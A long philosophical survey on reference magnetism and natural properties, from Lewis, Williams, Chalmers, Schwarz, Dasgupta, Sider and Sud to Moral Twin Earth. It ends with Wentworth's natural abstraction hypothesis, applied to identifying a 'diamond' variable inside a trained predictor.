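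Williams applies the method to everything that people regard as too obvious to question. Suppose these platitudes are consistent and leave open whether there are infinitely many things. We can then interpret them in terms of the numbers below some finite *n*. To say what a predicate such as "cat" is true of, we list the numbers. The lists for all the words together contain *m* connectives. *m* is immense, but it stays the same whatever the physical world is made of, because the interpretation mentions only numbers.

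The ordinary interpretation's score depends on what the world is made of. A world could be exactly like ours from the quarks up, except that its quarks consist of smaller particles. Its perfectly natural properties would be one layer further down, so every definition that began with quarks would be longer. There could be any number of further layers, and in some of these worlds the ordinary interpretation scores worse than *m*.

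Suppose, for example, that there are 1,000 things and 100 predicates. Defining each predicate by a list of up to 1,000 numbers takes at most 999 uses of "or", so the numerical interpretation needs fewer than 100,000 connectives, plus a fixed number for defining the numbers themselves. Suppose also that the ordinary definitions total 60,000 connectives when quarks are the bottom layer, and that each extra layer doubles the total. With one more layer, the total rises to 120,000 and the numerical interpretation scores better, although the people in that world live and talk exactly as they did before.

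Williams calls such a world Pythagorean. When its inhabitants seem to be talking about cats, Lewis's theory implies that they are not referring to cats, because the interpretation in terms of numbers fits equally well and is more eligible. This is hard to believe, because nobody expects the meaning of "cat" to depend on what lies beneath the quarks. Our own world may be Pythagorean too, since both totals are enormous and Williams sees no grounds for thinking that the numerical one is larger. Even if the ordinary interpretation is more eligible here, we have no reason to think so, and we would not know what our own words refer to. This is worse than the indeterminacy that Lewis set out to avoid, because Putnam's argument left cats as a possible referent of "cat", alongside cherries, and this one may rule them out.

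The argument treats fit as only a matter of making the platitudes true. A theory of reference that also required the right causal links or conventions of use might exclude the numbers before considering naturalness. Williams left open whether Lewis's own theory of linguistic conventions could avoid the argument in this way. He also conceded that the argument is unlikely to persuade people about their own language. Anyone who accepts arithmetic already believes in infinitely many things, so the finite construction doesn't cover everything they believe. The argument works best for a third party who has no opinion about infinity. Nobody has calculated either total for the actual world. The argument still shows that a short definition in the terms of physics doesn't guarantee the right referent.

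### Three repairs

Williams then examined three ways to save the idea that some things are better candidates for reference than others. He was more hopeful about them in 2010 than in 2011.

Macronaturalism holds that perfectly natural properties occur wherever there are laws, causes and objective resemblances, including in geology, biology and ecology, and not only in fundamental physics, as Lewis assumed. If being a cat is perfectly natural, it needs no definition, and extra layers beneath the quarks make no difference to its score. But artefacts such as shoes, most everyday verbs and many ethical terms would still need definitions that nobody knows how to give. If biological properties are fundamental in their own right, one might also expect that two exact physical duplicates could differ biologically. And if psychology and semantics count as sciences of the same sort, reference itself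 might be a perfectly natural relation, although the aim was to explain reference in other terms. In 2010, Williams wrote that he would not be comfortable relying on macronaturalism, and by 2011 he was objecting that it revises our whole picture of the world's fundamental structure for the sake of one small part of it, linguistic representation.

Comparative naturalism gives up on definitions and takes "more natural than" as basic. We are surer that green is more natural than grue than we are of any definition of green, so this has some appeal. The difficulty is that a theory of reference has to rank whole interpretations, and a ranking of single properties may not supply one. Williams imagines three interpretations, A, B and C, of a language with three predicates:

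| Word | Most natural referent | Second | Least natural referent |
|---|---|---|---|
| "rock" | A's | B's | C's |
| "tree" | B's | C's | A's |
| "human" | C's | A's | B's |

A does better than B on two of the three words, B does better than C on two, and C does better than A on two. The same cycle can arise when three voters rank three candidates. Lewis could avoid it by adding up the lengths of the definitions, but a ranking alone contains no quantities to add. Anyone who posits degrees of naturalness that can be added has to accept a lot of structure as basic and unexplained. Williams thought it would be better to treat the eligibility of whole theories as basic, though he doubted that many people would accept this. His 2011 draft describes comparative naturalism as seriously underdeveloped.

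Parochial eligibility keeps Lewis's method but drops the link with naturalness. Definitions start from an ordinary language such as English instead of from physics, so being a shoe scores very well and a long list of numbers scores badly. Suppose French speakers apply "vert" to slightly bluer shades than English speakers call "green". "Vert" should then refer to those bluer shades. But that range is complicated to define in English and green is simple, so the measure favours green as the referent of "vert". The measure does even worse with beings whose world contains kinds that English has no words for. The account may also be circular, since "refers" is itself an English word.

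In 2010, Williams thought some version of this could work. One could remove words for meaning and belief, add words for all the neighbouring shades, and discard confused terms. Or one could use the combined vocabulary of physics, chemistry and biology. But the choice of starting vocabulary would still be arbitrary. For instance, being a spork would be a favoured kind if we started from the English of 2000, but not from the English of 1900.

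He defended this arbitrariness with an argument from the philosopher Hartry Field. Alongside reference, there is a permuted relation, reference\*, that links our words to different things but gives every whole sentence the same truth conditions. If the rest of our theorising needs only those truth conditions, choosing reference over reference\* is like choosing which side of the road to drive on. Either side will do, though a rule that switched sides at midday would be perverse. Williams therefore held that a parochial theory would be good enough if nothing better turned up. The following year, he made the verdict depend on whether reference explains anything. If it does, a miscellaneous list of favoured kinds cannot be part of what reference consists in.

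Under parochial eligibility, which kinds are favoured depends on who is interpreting. For translation between a person and a machine, this gives up the most attractive feature of Lewis's proposal, a standard that depends on neither of them. A property with a short definition in the owner's vocabulary may need a very long one in terms of the predictor's variables, and vice versa.

### Gold and Europe

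Even a perfect measure of naturalness would not settle how much weight naturalness has relative to fit. Chalmers, in *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, first distinguishes two ways naturalness might affect reference. On weak reference magnetism, it does so through the speakers' own theory. For example, if people use "electron" for whatever natural kind plays a certain role in physics and chemistry, naturalness matters because it is part of what they have in mind. On strong reference magnetism, which Chalmers attributes to Lewis, naturalness matters whatever the speakers have in mind, and it is the only thing outside their theory that matters. Schwarz's 2004 classification used the same labels differently, for how much weight naturalness carries.

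People have applied the word "gold" both to the element and to fool's gold, a mineral that looks like it. More of what they said would be true if the word referred to both substances, but it refers only to the element, partly because the element is a more natural kind. Naturalness here overrides what Chalmers calls thin fit, which leaves out any preference speakers have for natural kinds. Thick fit includes that preference. It favours the element too, because when people learned how the two substances differ, they judged for themselves that fool's gold isn't gold. The same may be true of the jewellers who called ten imitations "diamond". If they would take back those ten judgements on learning the facts, the carbon crystal fits their usage better after all.

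Chalmers therefore asks whether naturalness can override thick fit, that is, whether a word could refer to something other than what its speakers would pick out after learning all the relevant empirical facts and thinking carefully.

If naturalness could override our beliefs about what a word refers to, "Europe" might not refer to the region with a very irregular outline that we take it to mean. It might refer to a rectangle in roughly the same place, because a rectangle is simpler, and most of our beliefs about Europe's borders would then be false however good our maps were. Naturalness might also override explicit stipulations. In *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, Schwarz (2006) imagines introducing the word "poiu" for anything that is either the number 7 or a member of the Bush administration. Being a member of the Bush administration is a far more natural property, so the word might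 mean only that, without anyone knowing.

Chalmers finds this view coherent but sees little reason to believe it. The main linguistic evidence that naturalness affects reference comes from speakers' judgments about cases such as gold, so a theory on which naturalness overrules those judgments undermines its own evidence. He also considers a milder version, on which people who learned the correct theory of reference would realise that Europe is rectangular, but this still implies that everyone except a few philosophers is badly wrong about Europe's shape.

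If naturalness never overrides informed judgment, then wherever it affects what a word refers to, speakers' judgments already reflect that effect. The obvious explanation is that they meant to refer to a natural kind all along. This would also explain why naturalness seems to matter a good deal for "mass", less for "weight" and less again for "Canberra", in line with how natural we expect each to be. Lewis had argued similarly that causal connections matter to reference mainly when speakers have them in mind, and Chalmers uses the same kind of argument against Lewis's own naturalness constraint.

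Schwarz gives the same explanation of a story that philosophers often tell to support magnetism, in which people who called whales fish were wrong because "fish" had always referred to a biological kind that excludes whales. Schwarz doubts that this happened. If it did, he thinks it was because speakers already understood a fish to be something that resembles other fish in its biology and ancestry. Other words, such as "bachelor", have no such condition, so nobody could discover that a man isn't a bachelor because he lacks some hidden feature that typical bachelors share.

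People can still be wrong when naturalness is restricted in this way. People who believed that nitric acid never damages silver would presumably say, after learning the chemistry, that they had been mistaken about silver. Their informed judgment agrees with naturalness in this case, so neither has to override the other.

### Breaking ties without trumping

But weak magnetism cannot be the whole account. If every word gets its referent from the speakers' theory, the word "natural" does too, and Newman's problem returns because we can reinterpret "natural" along with everything else. Something outside the theory has to constrain reference. A defender of strong magnetism can therefore say that naturalness never overrides thick fit, but does determine which assignment is correct when several fit equally well. This would rule out Putnam's reinterpretation of "cat" as referring to cherries, without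 making "Europe" refer to a rectangle.

Chalmers thinks this may be the strong magnetist's best option but finds it suspicious, because the supposed outside influence of naturalness almost exactly matches speakers' existing preference for natural kinds. If speakers' theory already describes the referents of their words as natural, the outside influence is needed only for the word "natural". That word would refer to naturalness because naturalness is itself an extremely natural property, and the speakers' theory would then determine what their other words refer to. Chalmers calls this picture aesthetically pleasing but odd, and takes this as a reason to look for other constraints.

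This argument is weaker than the objection about Europe. It shows that naturalness would have a small and peculiar role as a tie-breaker, but it doesn't rule that role out, and the owner of the vault often needs only a tie-breaker. The argument also implies that she needs naturalness only where she would otherwise remain undecided. If she would say firmly that she meant this very crystal after learning about exact duplicates and the limits of her tests, her own judgment settles the question.

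Chalmers tentatively prefers a view that gives naturalness a role of about this size. He suggests that our most basic concepts get their content from conscious experience, or from direct acquaintance with things such as colours, and that other concepts get theirs from how people reason with them. Either naturalness or standards of good reasoning then fills in what people's dispositions leave open, or corrects for irrationality. For example, someone who adds badly may accept "65 + 78 = 5", as a person who meant quaddition would, and still mean addition. Naturalness may override her actual judgment, but not the one she would make if she reasoned properly. Chalmers calls this intermediate reference magnetism, and says that turning the sketch into a full theory would take an enormous amount of work.

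### Whether Lewis held the view

Most of this discussion assumes that Lewis believed what he wrote in "Putnam's Paradox". Schwarz has argued since 2006 that Lewis did not, at greatest length in his 2014 paper "Against Magnetism". In 2019, Frederique Janssen-Lauret and Fraser MacBride replied that Lewis meant what he wrote, and they claimed to have decisive evidence from his letters.

Elsewhere, Lewis explained language by conventions. English speakers have a convention of saying "it's raining" only when it is raining, which everyone tries to follow and expects others to follow. Such conventions govern whole sentences, and Schwarz notes that there is no convention to mean London by "London". A grammar (a systematic assignment of meanings) has to yield the right conditions of use for whole sentences, and on Schwarz's reading Lewis didn't mind if several assignments to single words did this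 equally well. Naturalness enters this account directly only for sentences too long for anyone to use. No convention covers them, so their meaning comes from the most natural extension of the rules that govern shorter sentences.

Schwarz gives three reasons for thinking that Lewis never endorsed the theory presented in "Putnam's Paradox". First, the theory has faults that Lewis could hardly have missed. For example, it takes the meanings of "and", "not" and "every" for granted, and it cannot handle a very small language. If a community's only sentences were "it's raining", "it's snowing" and "the sun is shining", they could still have definite meanings, but no theory built from them could fix those meanings. Second, the theory gives no role to conventions, which were central to everything else Lewis wrote about language. Third, Lewis warns in both papers that present the theory that it would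 be better to begin with thought.

Janssen-Lauret and MacBride saw no conflict between "Putnam's Paradox" and Lewis's earlier work. In the passages that Schwarz quotes, they say that the earlier work explained the truth conditions of sentences but not the reference of single words. On their reading, "Putnam's Paradox" then explained reference by taking the right referents to be those that make ideal theory true, given the truth conditions that convention has already established.

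Schwarz replied with the example of a community that wrongly believes that all birds breathe fire but is right about everything else. Birds use air sacs to breathe, and using air sacs is a fairly natural property. If "breathe fire" referred to using air sacs, the community's whole theory would be true, so the method in "Putnam's Paradox" may select that referent. By convention, however, "all birds breathe fire" is true only if birds breathe fire, so the referents the method assigns to the words may not give the sentence its conventional truth condition.

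In the discussion below the post, Janssen-Lauret and MacBride had already said that their method considers only referents that agree with the conventional truth conditions. This excludes the air sacs, but it also means that naturalness only breaks ties between assignments that give every sentence the same truth conditions, so it can never make a sentence false that would otherwise have been true. Schwarz regards this view as coherent but different from the one in "Putnam's Paradox", whose main purpose was to explain how a well-tested theory could still be false.

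The documents don't settle whether Lewis endorsed the theory in "Putnam's Paradox". In a 1988 letter, he discussed Putnam's argument but said he was "joining Putnam in ignoring the difference between interpreting thought and interpreting language". In a 2001 letter, he wrote that thought or language needs reference magnetism to have fairly determinate content. Schwarz thinks the strongest evidence against his own reading is a footnote in "Many, but Almost One", where Lewis says that some things are by nature more eligible to be "referents or objects of thought" and win by default when we do nothing to favour a rival. Schwarz admits that his 2014 paper wrongly described this footnote as being about thought alone. He was around 99% confident that Lewis didn't endorse the theory, and 80 to 90% confident in his own account of what Lewis believed instead. Janssen-Lauret and MacBride think the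 theory is Lewis's but false. Brian Weatherson accepts many of Schwarz's criticisms of the usual reading but thinks that reading is partly right.

### Words or thoughts

The dispute matters here because it affects how we would use naturalness to work out what a word refers to. If naturalness constrains words directly, we can compare how natural a word's candidate referents are. A word could then refer to something that none of its speakers intend, as "poiu" does. If naturalness constrains thoughts, we first have to work out what the speakers believe and want, and naturalness affects their words only through those beliefs and desires.

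Schwarz illustrates the second possibility with a customer who orders mushroom soup. As in Lewis's own argument about thought, everything she does also fits a perverse interpretation. On that interpretation, she wants soup that turns into a kangaroo whenever nobody is looking, and this is what she means by "ordinary mushroom soup". If the greater naturalness of soup shows that she is thinking of soup, it also helps to explain why "mushroom soup" means what it does in her community. But nothing in this account selects a referent for the word independently of the people who use it.

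In a 2011 draft, Williams recommends considering a similar shift. If we could explain in some other way how a person can have a belief about a particular square and its redness, the conventions connecting sentences with such beliefs would leave little room for permutations. He warns that this moves the problem to the theory of thought without solving it. It may be easier to solve there, because names have no intrinsic connection with what they name, whereas it seems no accident that squarish perceptions represent squares.

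Schwarz doubts that naturalness plays much of a role even in the theory of thought. When we interpret people, we also assume that they share most of our basic expectations and desires, and this assumption alone may exclude the kangaroo soup. We need such an assumption anyway. Lewis's favourite example of a perverse interpretation was a basic desire for a saucer of mud, and naturalness would do little to exclude it, since mud is hardly less natural than mushroom soup.

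## 2016 to 2026: Why natural properties should fix reference, and whether value words have them

A theory of reference that uses naturalness, even if only to break ties, assumes that properties should be ranked by naturalness rather than in some other way. Someone could rank grue above green and use that ranking to define a different relation between words and things. Since 2016, philosophers have argued about what would make that person wrong, how speakers could know the correct ranking, and whether it extends to words such as "some" and "right".

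### A rival to naturalness

Dasgupta's *Realism and the Absence of Value* (2018) challenges realism about natural properties. Realists hold that a theory in natural terms describes the world better than an equally true theory in grue-like terms, and that it is more reasonable to expect the next emerald to be green than grue. Dasgupta asks what could give natural properties this special value.

Sider (2022), in *Dasgupta's Detonation*, presents the problem with invented words. A "shmatural" property stands to a natural one as grue stands to green. "Shmeference" works as reference does on Lewis's account, except that it favours shmatural properties. If everything people have called green is also grue, then "green" refers to green things and shmefers to grue things. Lewis could say that reference simply is the relation that favours natural properties. But shmeference is just as truly the relation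 that favours shmatural ones, and both relations exist, since anyone can define them. Lewis would still have to explain why we should care about reference and not shmeference.

One answer, from Goodman, is that we should make predictions with "green" because people have a long record of doing so. A realist cannot accept this, because it makes the value of naturalness depend on human habit. Dasgupta surveyed the other possible answers and found none of them satisfactory. He agrees that we should theorise in terms of green rather than grue, but suggests returning to something like Goodman's view, on which the world is "a structureless mess" and the categories come from us.

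If he is right, a translator between a person and a machine needs an accurate account of how people classify things. Where human habits don't determine what a word refers to, divisions in the world could not determine it either, because those divisions would also be products of the same habits.

### Sider's reply

A quick reply, which Sider adapts from remarks by the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer, is that Dasgupta has changed the subject. We asked what scientists should aim for, and part of what "should" means is that they should aim for laws, which are simple generalisations about natural properties. Other people could use "should" for a rival relation that favours shmatural generalisations, but that wouldn't bear on our question.

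Sider thinks this is too quick. He compares it with P. F. Strawson's defence of induction, that relying on past experience is part of what we mean by "reasonable". A different community might become less confident that the next raven will be black each time they see a black one. They could defend this by saying it is part of what they mean by "reasonable". If Strawson has nothing to add, his answer seems to depend on an arbitrary choice of meaning.

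Sider asks when a rival meaning makes a claim less than objective. Some bars serve a sour apple drink in a V-shaped glass and call it a martini. Whether it is one seems to be up to us, because we could easily have used "martini" more strictly for the same purpose. Suppose that there is exactly one lithium atom on Mars, and let "lithium-minus" mean all lithium except that atom. "There is lithium on Mars" would be false if "lithium" meant lithium-minus, yet the claim is perfectly objective. Sider's explanation is that lithium-minus is a much less natural property than lithium. On his account, a sentence fails to be objective only if its truth value changes under another meaning that is as natural as the actual one and would let the word serve the same purpose.

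He then applies this test to "scientists ought to aim for laws". He assumes that the correct account of "ought" involves natural properties. For example, perhaps scientists ought to look for simple generalisations in natural terms because many such generalisations are true in their world. A rival "ought" would involve shmatural properties instead, so it would be far less natural and could not undermine the objectivity of the original claim.

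This shows that a realist can consistently regard the value of naturalness as objective. But it gives someone who has not already accepted naturalness no reason to agree, because the test for objectivity itself depends on naturalness. If we replace naturalness with shmaturalness throughout, we get a test for "shmobjectivity", which the rival's claims pass. Sider knows this, and replies that the realist's network of concepts is the more natural one, and that a realist only needs to be able to resist Dasgupta and does not have to convince him or even someone undecided.

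Lewis was in a stronger position when he replied to Putnam, because a constraint on reference can hold even if no one can defend it. Dasgupta can grant that the constraint exists and still ask why it deserves more attention than its rivals.

In *Objectivity as a Normative Notion (Twice Over)*, Dasgupta (2023) extends his challenge to objectivity itself, arguing that value is part of what objectivity is and that this value cannot be reduced to any other facts about the world. If so, Sider's definition leaves out something essential. But Dasgupta has also argued that no such irreducible value exists, so the two claims together seem to imply that nothing is objective. In a January 2026 draft on truth and correspondence, he returns to Putnam's paradox and argues that Putnam did not take his own argument far enough.

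Andrews (2023), in *Realism and the Value of Explanation*, argues that opponents of realism, such as Dasgupta, face a challenge similar to the one he raises for realists. For instance, someone who prefers "green" to "grue" because people have long used it has to explain why long use matters, rather than some grue-like rival to it. If both sides face the problem, it is not a special reason to give up naturalness, though realists still lack an answer that would persuade a neutral party.

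### How speakers could know where the joints are

Tim Button and Jared Warren have pressed a different objection on Putnam's behalf. They ask how we could find out which properties are better candidates for reference, even if some really are. Without knowing this, we could not tell whether a given word has one especially natural candidate near it, several, or none.

On Lewis's account, such ignorance doesn't prevent reference, but it may prevent speakers from knowing what they refer to. This is the more pressing problem for the owner of the vault, because to choose among the machine's variables, she has to recognise which one corresponds to the most natural candidate.

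The best defence of magnetism starts from Goodman's work on prediction. We already treat some properties as suitable for generalising from examined cases to new ones, and we revise these opinions as our predictions succeed or fail. For example, someone who grouped whales with fish and expected them to have gills would have a reason to regroup them when that prediction failed. If the properties suitable for prediction are also the ones that attract reference, then anyone who trusts ordinary scientific reasoning already claims to know roughly which properties are natural, and magnetism adds no further mystery.

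The reply has two weak points. First, past success cannot identify natural properties by itself, because green and grue have the same record so far. We also need some initial preference for green, and we have to be lucky that the preference is a good one. This problem is familiar from the theory of induction. Second, Dasgupta's question comes up again, since he would ask why predicting with green is better than predicting with grue.

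The other weak point is the step from prediction to reference. A person can give theories about green things a higher initial probability without believing that anything in the world fixes what words mean. So the reply removes the extra problem of access only for someone who already has reason to think that the same properties matter for both prediction and reference.

### Whether "some" and "not" need joints too

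Knowing which properties are natural would let us rank the possible meanings of predicates, but Sider had argued that logical words need natural meanings too. Our past use of "everything" covers only the sentences we are disposed to use, so the word might have an odd meaning in others. An opponent could answer that ideally rational speakers with unlimited resources would have settled the meaning of every sentence.

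This answer doesn't help against two results that Sud proves in *Reference Magnetism Beyond the Predicate*. Both use reinterpretations that preserve the meaning of every sentence in the language, including sentences nobody will ever use. These reinterpretations also keep the referents of names the same and give every predicate a meaning at least as natural as its ordinary one.

Sud treats a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. He treats "some" as a rule that takes a property and returns a proposition. Given the property of being a cat, for example, it returns the proposition that something is a cat.

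Sud's first result assumes that our language cannot express some proposition *p*. This is plausible. If English had no word for knowledge or anything related to it, English speakers could not say that someone knows that grass is green, and some richer language can probably express propositions that ours cannot. Now consider the property that a thing has in exactly those worlds where *p* is true. No predicate of our language expresses this property, because applying such a predicate to anything would express *p*. Sud defines a deviant "some" that works normally for every other property, but returns the proposition that monkeys fly when given this one. No sentence of our language can give it this property, so every sentence keeps its meaning. The predicates have not changed, so their naturalness cannot rule out the deviant "some".

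This assumption can be challenged, because if our variables can stand for properties, "*x* has *y*" can express almost any proposition, given a suitable property for *y*. Sud accepts that his assumption may hold only if we don't talk about properties as things. But he thinks it would be bizarre if definite reference depended on whether we do, and he points out that a community that never talked about properties would still mean something definite by "some".

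A defender of Lewis might also be unconcerned, because the deviant "some" supports all the same inferences as the ordinary one. Sud's second result is harder to dismiss because it changes the meaning of a predicate. Let F be a predicate that nothing could satisfy, such as "not identical to itself". Sud reinterprets F as a perfectly natural property that no actual thing has or could have. To show that such properties are plausible, he imagines people in a world without quarks who have no words for quarks or their "flavours". We may be in the same position with exotic particles called "shuarks", some of which are "shup". We could not express the proposition that a particular merely possible shuark is shup.

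| Expression | Ordinary meaning | Reinterpreted meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "F" | A property nothing could have | Being shup |
| "*a* is F", where *a* names an actual thing | Impossible | Impossible, since no actual thing could be shup |
| "*x* is F", where *x* stands for a possible shuark | Impossible | A proposition we cannot express |
| "Something is F" | Impossible | Impossible, because of a change to "some" |

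The meanings in the third row differ, but "*x* is F" is not a complete sentence, because it has no definite meaning until something fixes what *x* stands for. To keep the difference from reaching complete sentences, Sud changes what the logical words mean. His new "some" works as if nothing could be shup, and his new "not" and "or" work as if the inexpressible propositions were impossible. He then proves, by building up expressions one step at a time, that every sentence means what it did before. Yet F now stands for a perfectly natural property, so its new meaning does at least as well on Lewis's ranking as its ordinary one.

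A defender of magnetism can exclude both reinterpretations by ranking the meanings of logical words by naturalness too. The ordinary meaning of "some" would then be more natural than one with an exception for shup things, much as addition is more natural than quaddition. This makes the theory much more ambitious, because it requires joints in nature that correspond to "some" and "not" as well as to mass and charge.

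The second result is limited because Sud's construction applies to a predicate that nothing could satisfy. He thinks more complicated constructions would work for other predicates, but he doesn't supply them. He has shown that ranking predicates is not enough to give every predicate a definite referent, but he hasn't shown that "diamond" might refer to glass.

### Two communities that disagree about what is right

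Words such as "right", "good" and "harm" raise a different problem, because people use them by different standards. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons described the best-known example, Moral Twin Earth, in 1991. It is a planet much like ours whose inhabitants use moral words as we do, to praise, blame and decide what to do, but apply them to different acts. In Sider's version, our word "right" picks out acts that maximise utility, or total well-being, while theirs picks out acts that comply with the categorical imperative, Kant's principle that one should act only on rules one could will everyone to follow.

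If each community's use determines what its word refers to, the two words refer to different properties. A person from Earth who says "it's right to break this promise" and a person from Twin Earth who says "it isn't right" could both be speaking truly. But they seem to disagree, and Horgan and Timmons argued that they mean the same thing by "right". The same argument applies to "good".

In 2016, Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson proposed reference magnetism as a solution. If one moral property is much more natural than its rivals, its naturalness can make both words refer to it. The two communities are then talking about the same property, and at least one of them is often wrong about it.

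Suppose that the two standards agree about 90 of 100 kinds of act. Maximising utility then fits all 100 of our verdicts and 90 of those on Twin Earth. If it is natural enough to make up for ten mismatches, both words refer to it, and the people on Twin Earth are wrong about ten kinds of act. If its naturalness can make up for only five, each word refers to its own community's property, and the two communities do not disagree.

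The proposal therefore works only if naturalness overrides fit. If people on Twin Earth would stand by their ten verdicts on reflection, naturalness has to override their informed judgment, and Chalmers found little reason to believe it can. The communities could instead intend "right" to refer to whatever natural property lies behind their moral practice. That shared intention would then do much to fix what the word refers to, but it might fail to do so if they cared more about their particular verdicts.

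Another objection is that magnetism favours simple moral theories. If a property is more natural when its definition is shorter, "produces the most pleasure" has an advantage over a theory with separate duties to keep promises, repair wrongs and help others, and exceptions for when these duties conflict. Suppose that everyone on both planets, after the best moral argument, came to accept the complicated theory. "Right" might still refer to producing the most pleasure, and their considered moral beliefs would then be false because their theory has a longer definition. Simplicity may be a reason to prefer one theory in physics to another, but it is much less clear that simplicity should count so heavily in ethics.

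A defender could reply that rightness is itself perfectly natural and needs no definition, so it could be natural even if the pattern of right acts is very complicated. This reply assumes that there is a fundamental moral property, which is a large part of what was in dispute. Sider calls an objection by Williams to the 2016 proposal powerful, and thinks that making naturalness relative may help. A property could then be natural for the purposes of ethics but not of physics. We would still need to know what makes one ranking of properties by naturalness correct for ethics. If our own moral outlook makes it correct, Twin Earth could have a different ranking, and the two communities would then no longer share a reference magnet.

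Sider thinks that complying with the categorical imperative is probably no less natural, in the relevant way, than maximising utility. He hopes that an account of what moral words are for would show that only one of them is a possible meaning for "right". He accepts that if it doesn't, some moral claims are not objective. Others could still be objective, because there may be no equally natural meaning on which it is right to torture vast numbers of innocent people for pleasure.

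Even a shared referent might not settle what the communities should do. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) discusses Timothy Williamson's suggestion that one community's value words may express more natural properties than another's. It accepts the suggestion but argues that the underlying problem concerns action, not truth or reference. Someone on Twin Earth could agree that "right" refers to maximising utility and still ask whether to do what is right.

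### If nothing natural lies behind "harm"

If no property is natural enough to attract the word "harm", its referent depends on which candidate fits how people use the word, and several may fit. One candidate is making people worse off than they were before. Another is making them worse off than they would otherwise have been.

| What happens | Worse off than before? | Worse off than otherwise? |
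|---|---|---|
| A thief empties someone's savings account | Yes | Yes |
| A vaccine leaves a healthy person with a sore arm but prevents a fatal illness | Yes | No |
| A clerk secretly cancels a grant that a student was about to receive | No | Yes |

The two definitions differ only in what they compare the person's situation with, and neither comparison is obviously more natural. People's considered judgments may still give a reason to choose one. Most people would probably say that the vaccine did no harm overall and that the clerk did harm the student, which favours the comparison with what would otherwise have happened. But by that standard, someone who decides against giving a stranger a present also harms the stranger. If people still disagree about such cases after careful reflection, "harm" has no single referent in those cases.

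The word would still have meaning. The thief harms the victim on both accounts, and on Sider's test that claim can be objective while a claim about the missing present is not. A machine could therefore answer "will this plan harm anyone?" in central cases. In other cases, whoever asks has to say which comparison they mean, because more information about the world would not settle the question.

Even that may not be enough, because "worse off" is a value word too. One person may judge how well off someone is by their pleasure and another by whether they get what they want, so people who agree on the comparison can still disagree about who has been harmed. John Wentworth has expressed a related doubt about whether human values are a natural abstraction.

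## 2020 to 2024: The natural abstraction hypothesis and the diamond in the vault

Lewis's account of naturalness is about what words and thoughts refer to, but it doesn't predict which variables a machine will contain after training. Someone who accepts it still can't tell whether a predictor has a variable for diamonds. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, worked on that question from 2020. He argued that the physical world makes some summaries far more useful than others, and that most learners with limited resources will come to use the more useful ones.

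### A forest with no trees marked on it

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth considers a simulation that tracks every molecule in a forest. It could predict anything about the trees, but nothing in it marks which molecules belong to a tree. To get those predictions out, we would need a very complicated rule, which Wentworth calls an embedding, for picking out the trees. Accurate prediction therefore doesn't guarantee that a model contains the concept of a tree in a usable form.

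Yet many neural networks do represent trees in a simple form, although nobody labelled any trees during training. Either a single neuron or a fixed combination of a few neurons responds to trees. Wentworth thought this couldn't be a quirk of one design, because it happens with various architectures and datasets.

Wentworth attributes this to the limited capacity of real networks. The simulation tracks every molecule from moment to moment, which no real network can do. The exact positions of the molecules in a tree make no predictable difference to anything across the valley, because the motion of the air in between hides their effects, but the tree's height and location do make a difference. A network with limited capacity therefore does better by keeping the height and location and dropping the molecules. Wentworth calls a concept a natural abstraction if it summarises all the information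 about a thing that is relevant far away, and if the summary doesn't depend much on what exactly counts as "far away".

This argument applies only to learners with limited computing power. A learner with enough computing power could predict better by tracking the molecules, and would not need the concept of a tree. Wentworth expected real systems to stay far below that level for the foreseeable future.

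### Three claims

In April 2021, Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis and split it into three claims, which can be true or false separately.

Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, the information relevant far away has many fewer dimensions than the system. The main reason to believe it is that science works. Billions of things could conceivably affect the speed of a sled on a hill, including the phase of the moon, but if we hold about a dozen of them fixed, the sled goes at the same speed every time. Wentworth argues in his slides on the hypothesis that something like this must be true fairly often for science to work as it does. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), who reviewed the research programme in *Natural Abstractions*, regard some version of abstractability as uncontentious.

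Human-compatibility is the claim that people use these same summaries in everyday thought and language. LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* page quotes Wentworth's strong version of the claim, that the summaries are "exactly the high-level abstract objects/concepts typically used by humans". His argument for it, in the podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (Filan, 2022), is based on how children learn words. A million black or white pixels can form 2^1,000,000 different images. Each possible meaning of "apple" sorts those images into apples and non-apples, so there are 2 to the power of 2^1,000,000 possible meanings. One labelled image rules out half of them. A child with no initial preference among the meanings would need to see every image labelled, but real children need only one or two examples. They must therefore already favour a small set of candidates, and Wentworth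 suggests that these are the natural abstractions.

The arithmetic shows that children strongly prefer some meanings over others, but not where the preference comes from. Children could share it because they have similar brains, in which case a machine might not share it.

Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of learners come to use roughly the same summaries. Chan and colleagues illustrate the reason with a mouse running from a cat. The movements of the cat's individual hairs don't affect the mouse in any way it could predict, but the cat's position and direction matter a great deal. An animal with quite different goals would also need to know where the cat was. If most learners have to predict similar things and can't keep track of everything, they should end up with similar summaries.

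Good performance alone doesn't guarantee convergence, though. Wentworth told Filan that a system could perform optimally while encrypting its inputs and decrypting its outputs, with apparent noise in between. He expected natural abstractions to arise because training also favours robust solutions, which still work when the data or the system's internal settings change slightly. This was a conjecture, and in 2021 he wrote that the tools needed to test the hypothesis didn't exist yet. Most measurements of convergence came later.

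The owner of the vault needs both human-compatibility and convergence. If machines converged on summaries that people didn't use, engineers could find the same variable in different machines but still not know which human concept it matched.

She also needs the natural abstractions to be well separated from one another. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a gear that turns at speed ω and has temperature *T*. One learner might track ω and another *T*, which would cause no confusion. But if learners could just as well track any mixture *a*ω + *bT*, the candidates would form a continuous range, and a listener couldn't work out from a few examples which one a word referred to. Wentworth claims that natural abstractions are roughly discrete, so that pointing somewhere near one is enough to pick it out. He allows that not everyone uses all of them. Islanders near the equator may have no concept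 of snow, but on his view they would recognise it as a distinct thing as soon as they saw it. Charlie Steiner, another writer on alignment, has suggested that there may be too many very similar abstractions for this to help.

### What stays relevant at a distance

A steel gear weighing 56 grams contains about 6 × 10²³ atoms, so describing their positions takes almost 2 × 10²⁴ numbers. The gear has 20 teeth and drives a second gear with 60 teeth, which drives a third with 30. If the first gear turns by 90°, five teeth go past, so the second gear turns by 30° and the third by 60°. To predict where the third gear's atoms will be, we need only one number about the first gear, the angle it has turned. Each atom in the first gear also vibrates and jostles its neighbours, but the neighbours' own vibrations swamp this effect long before it could reach the third gear.

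Let X be the positions of the atoms in the first gear, Y the positions of the atoms in the third, and θ the angle. Then, to a very good approximation,

P(X, Y | θ) = P(X | θ) × P(Y | θ).

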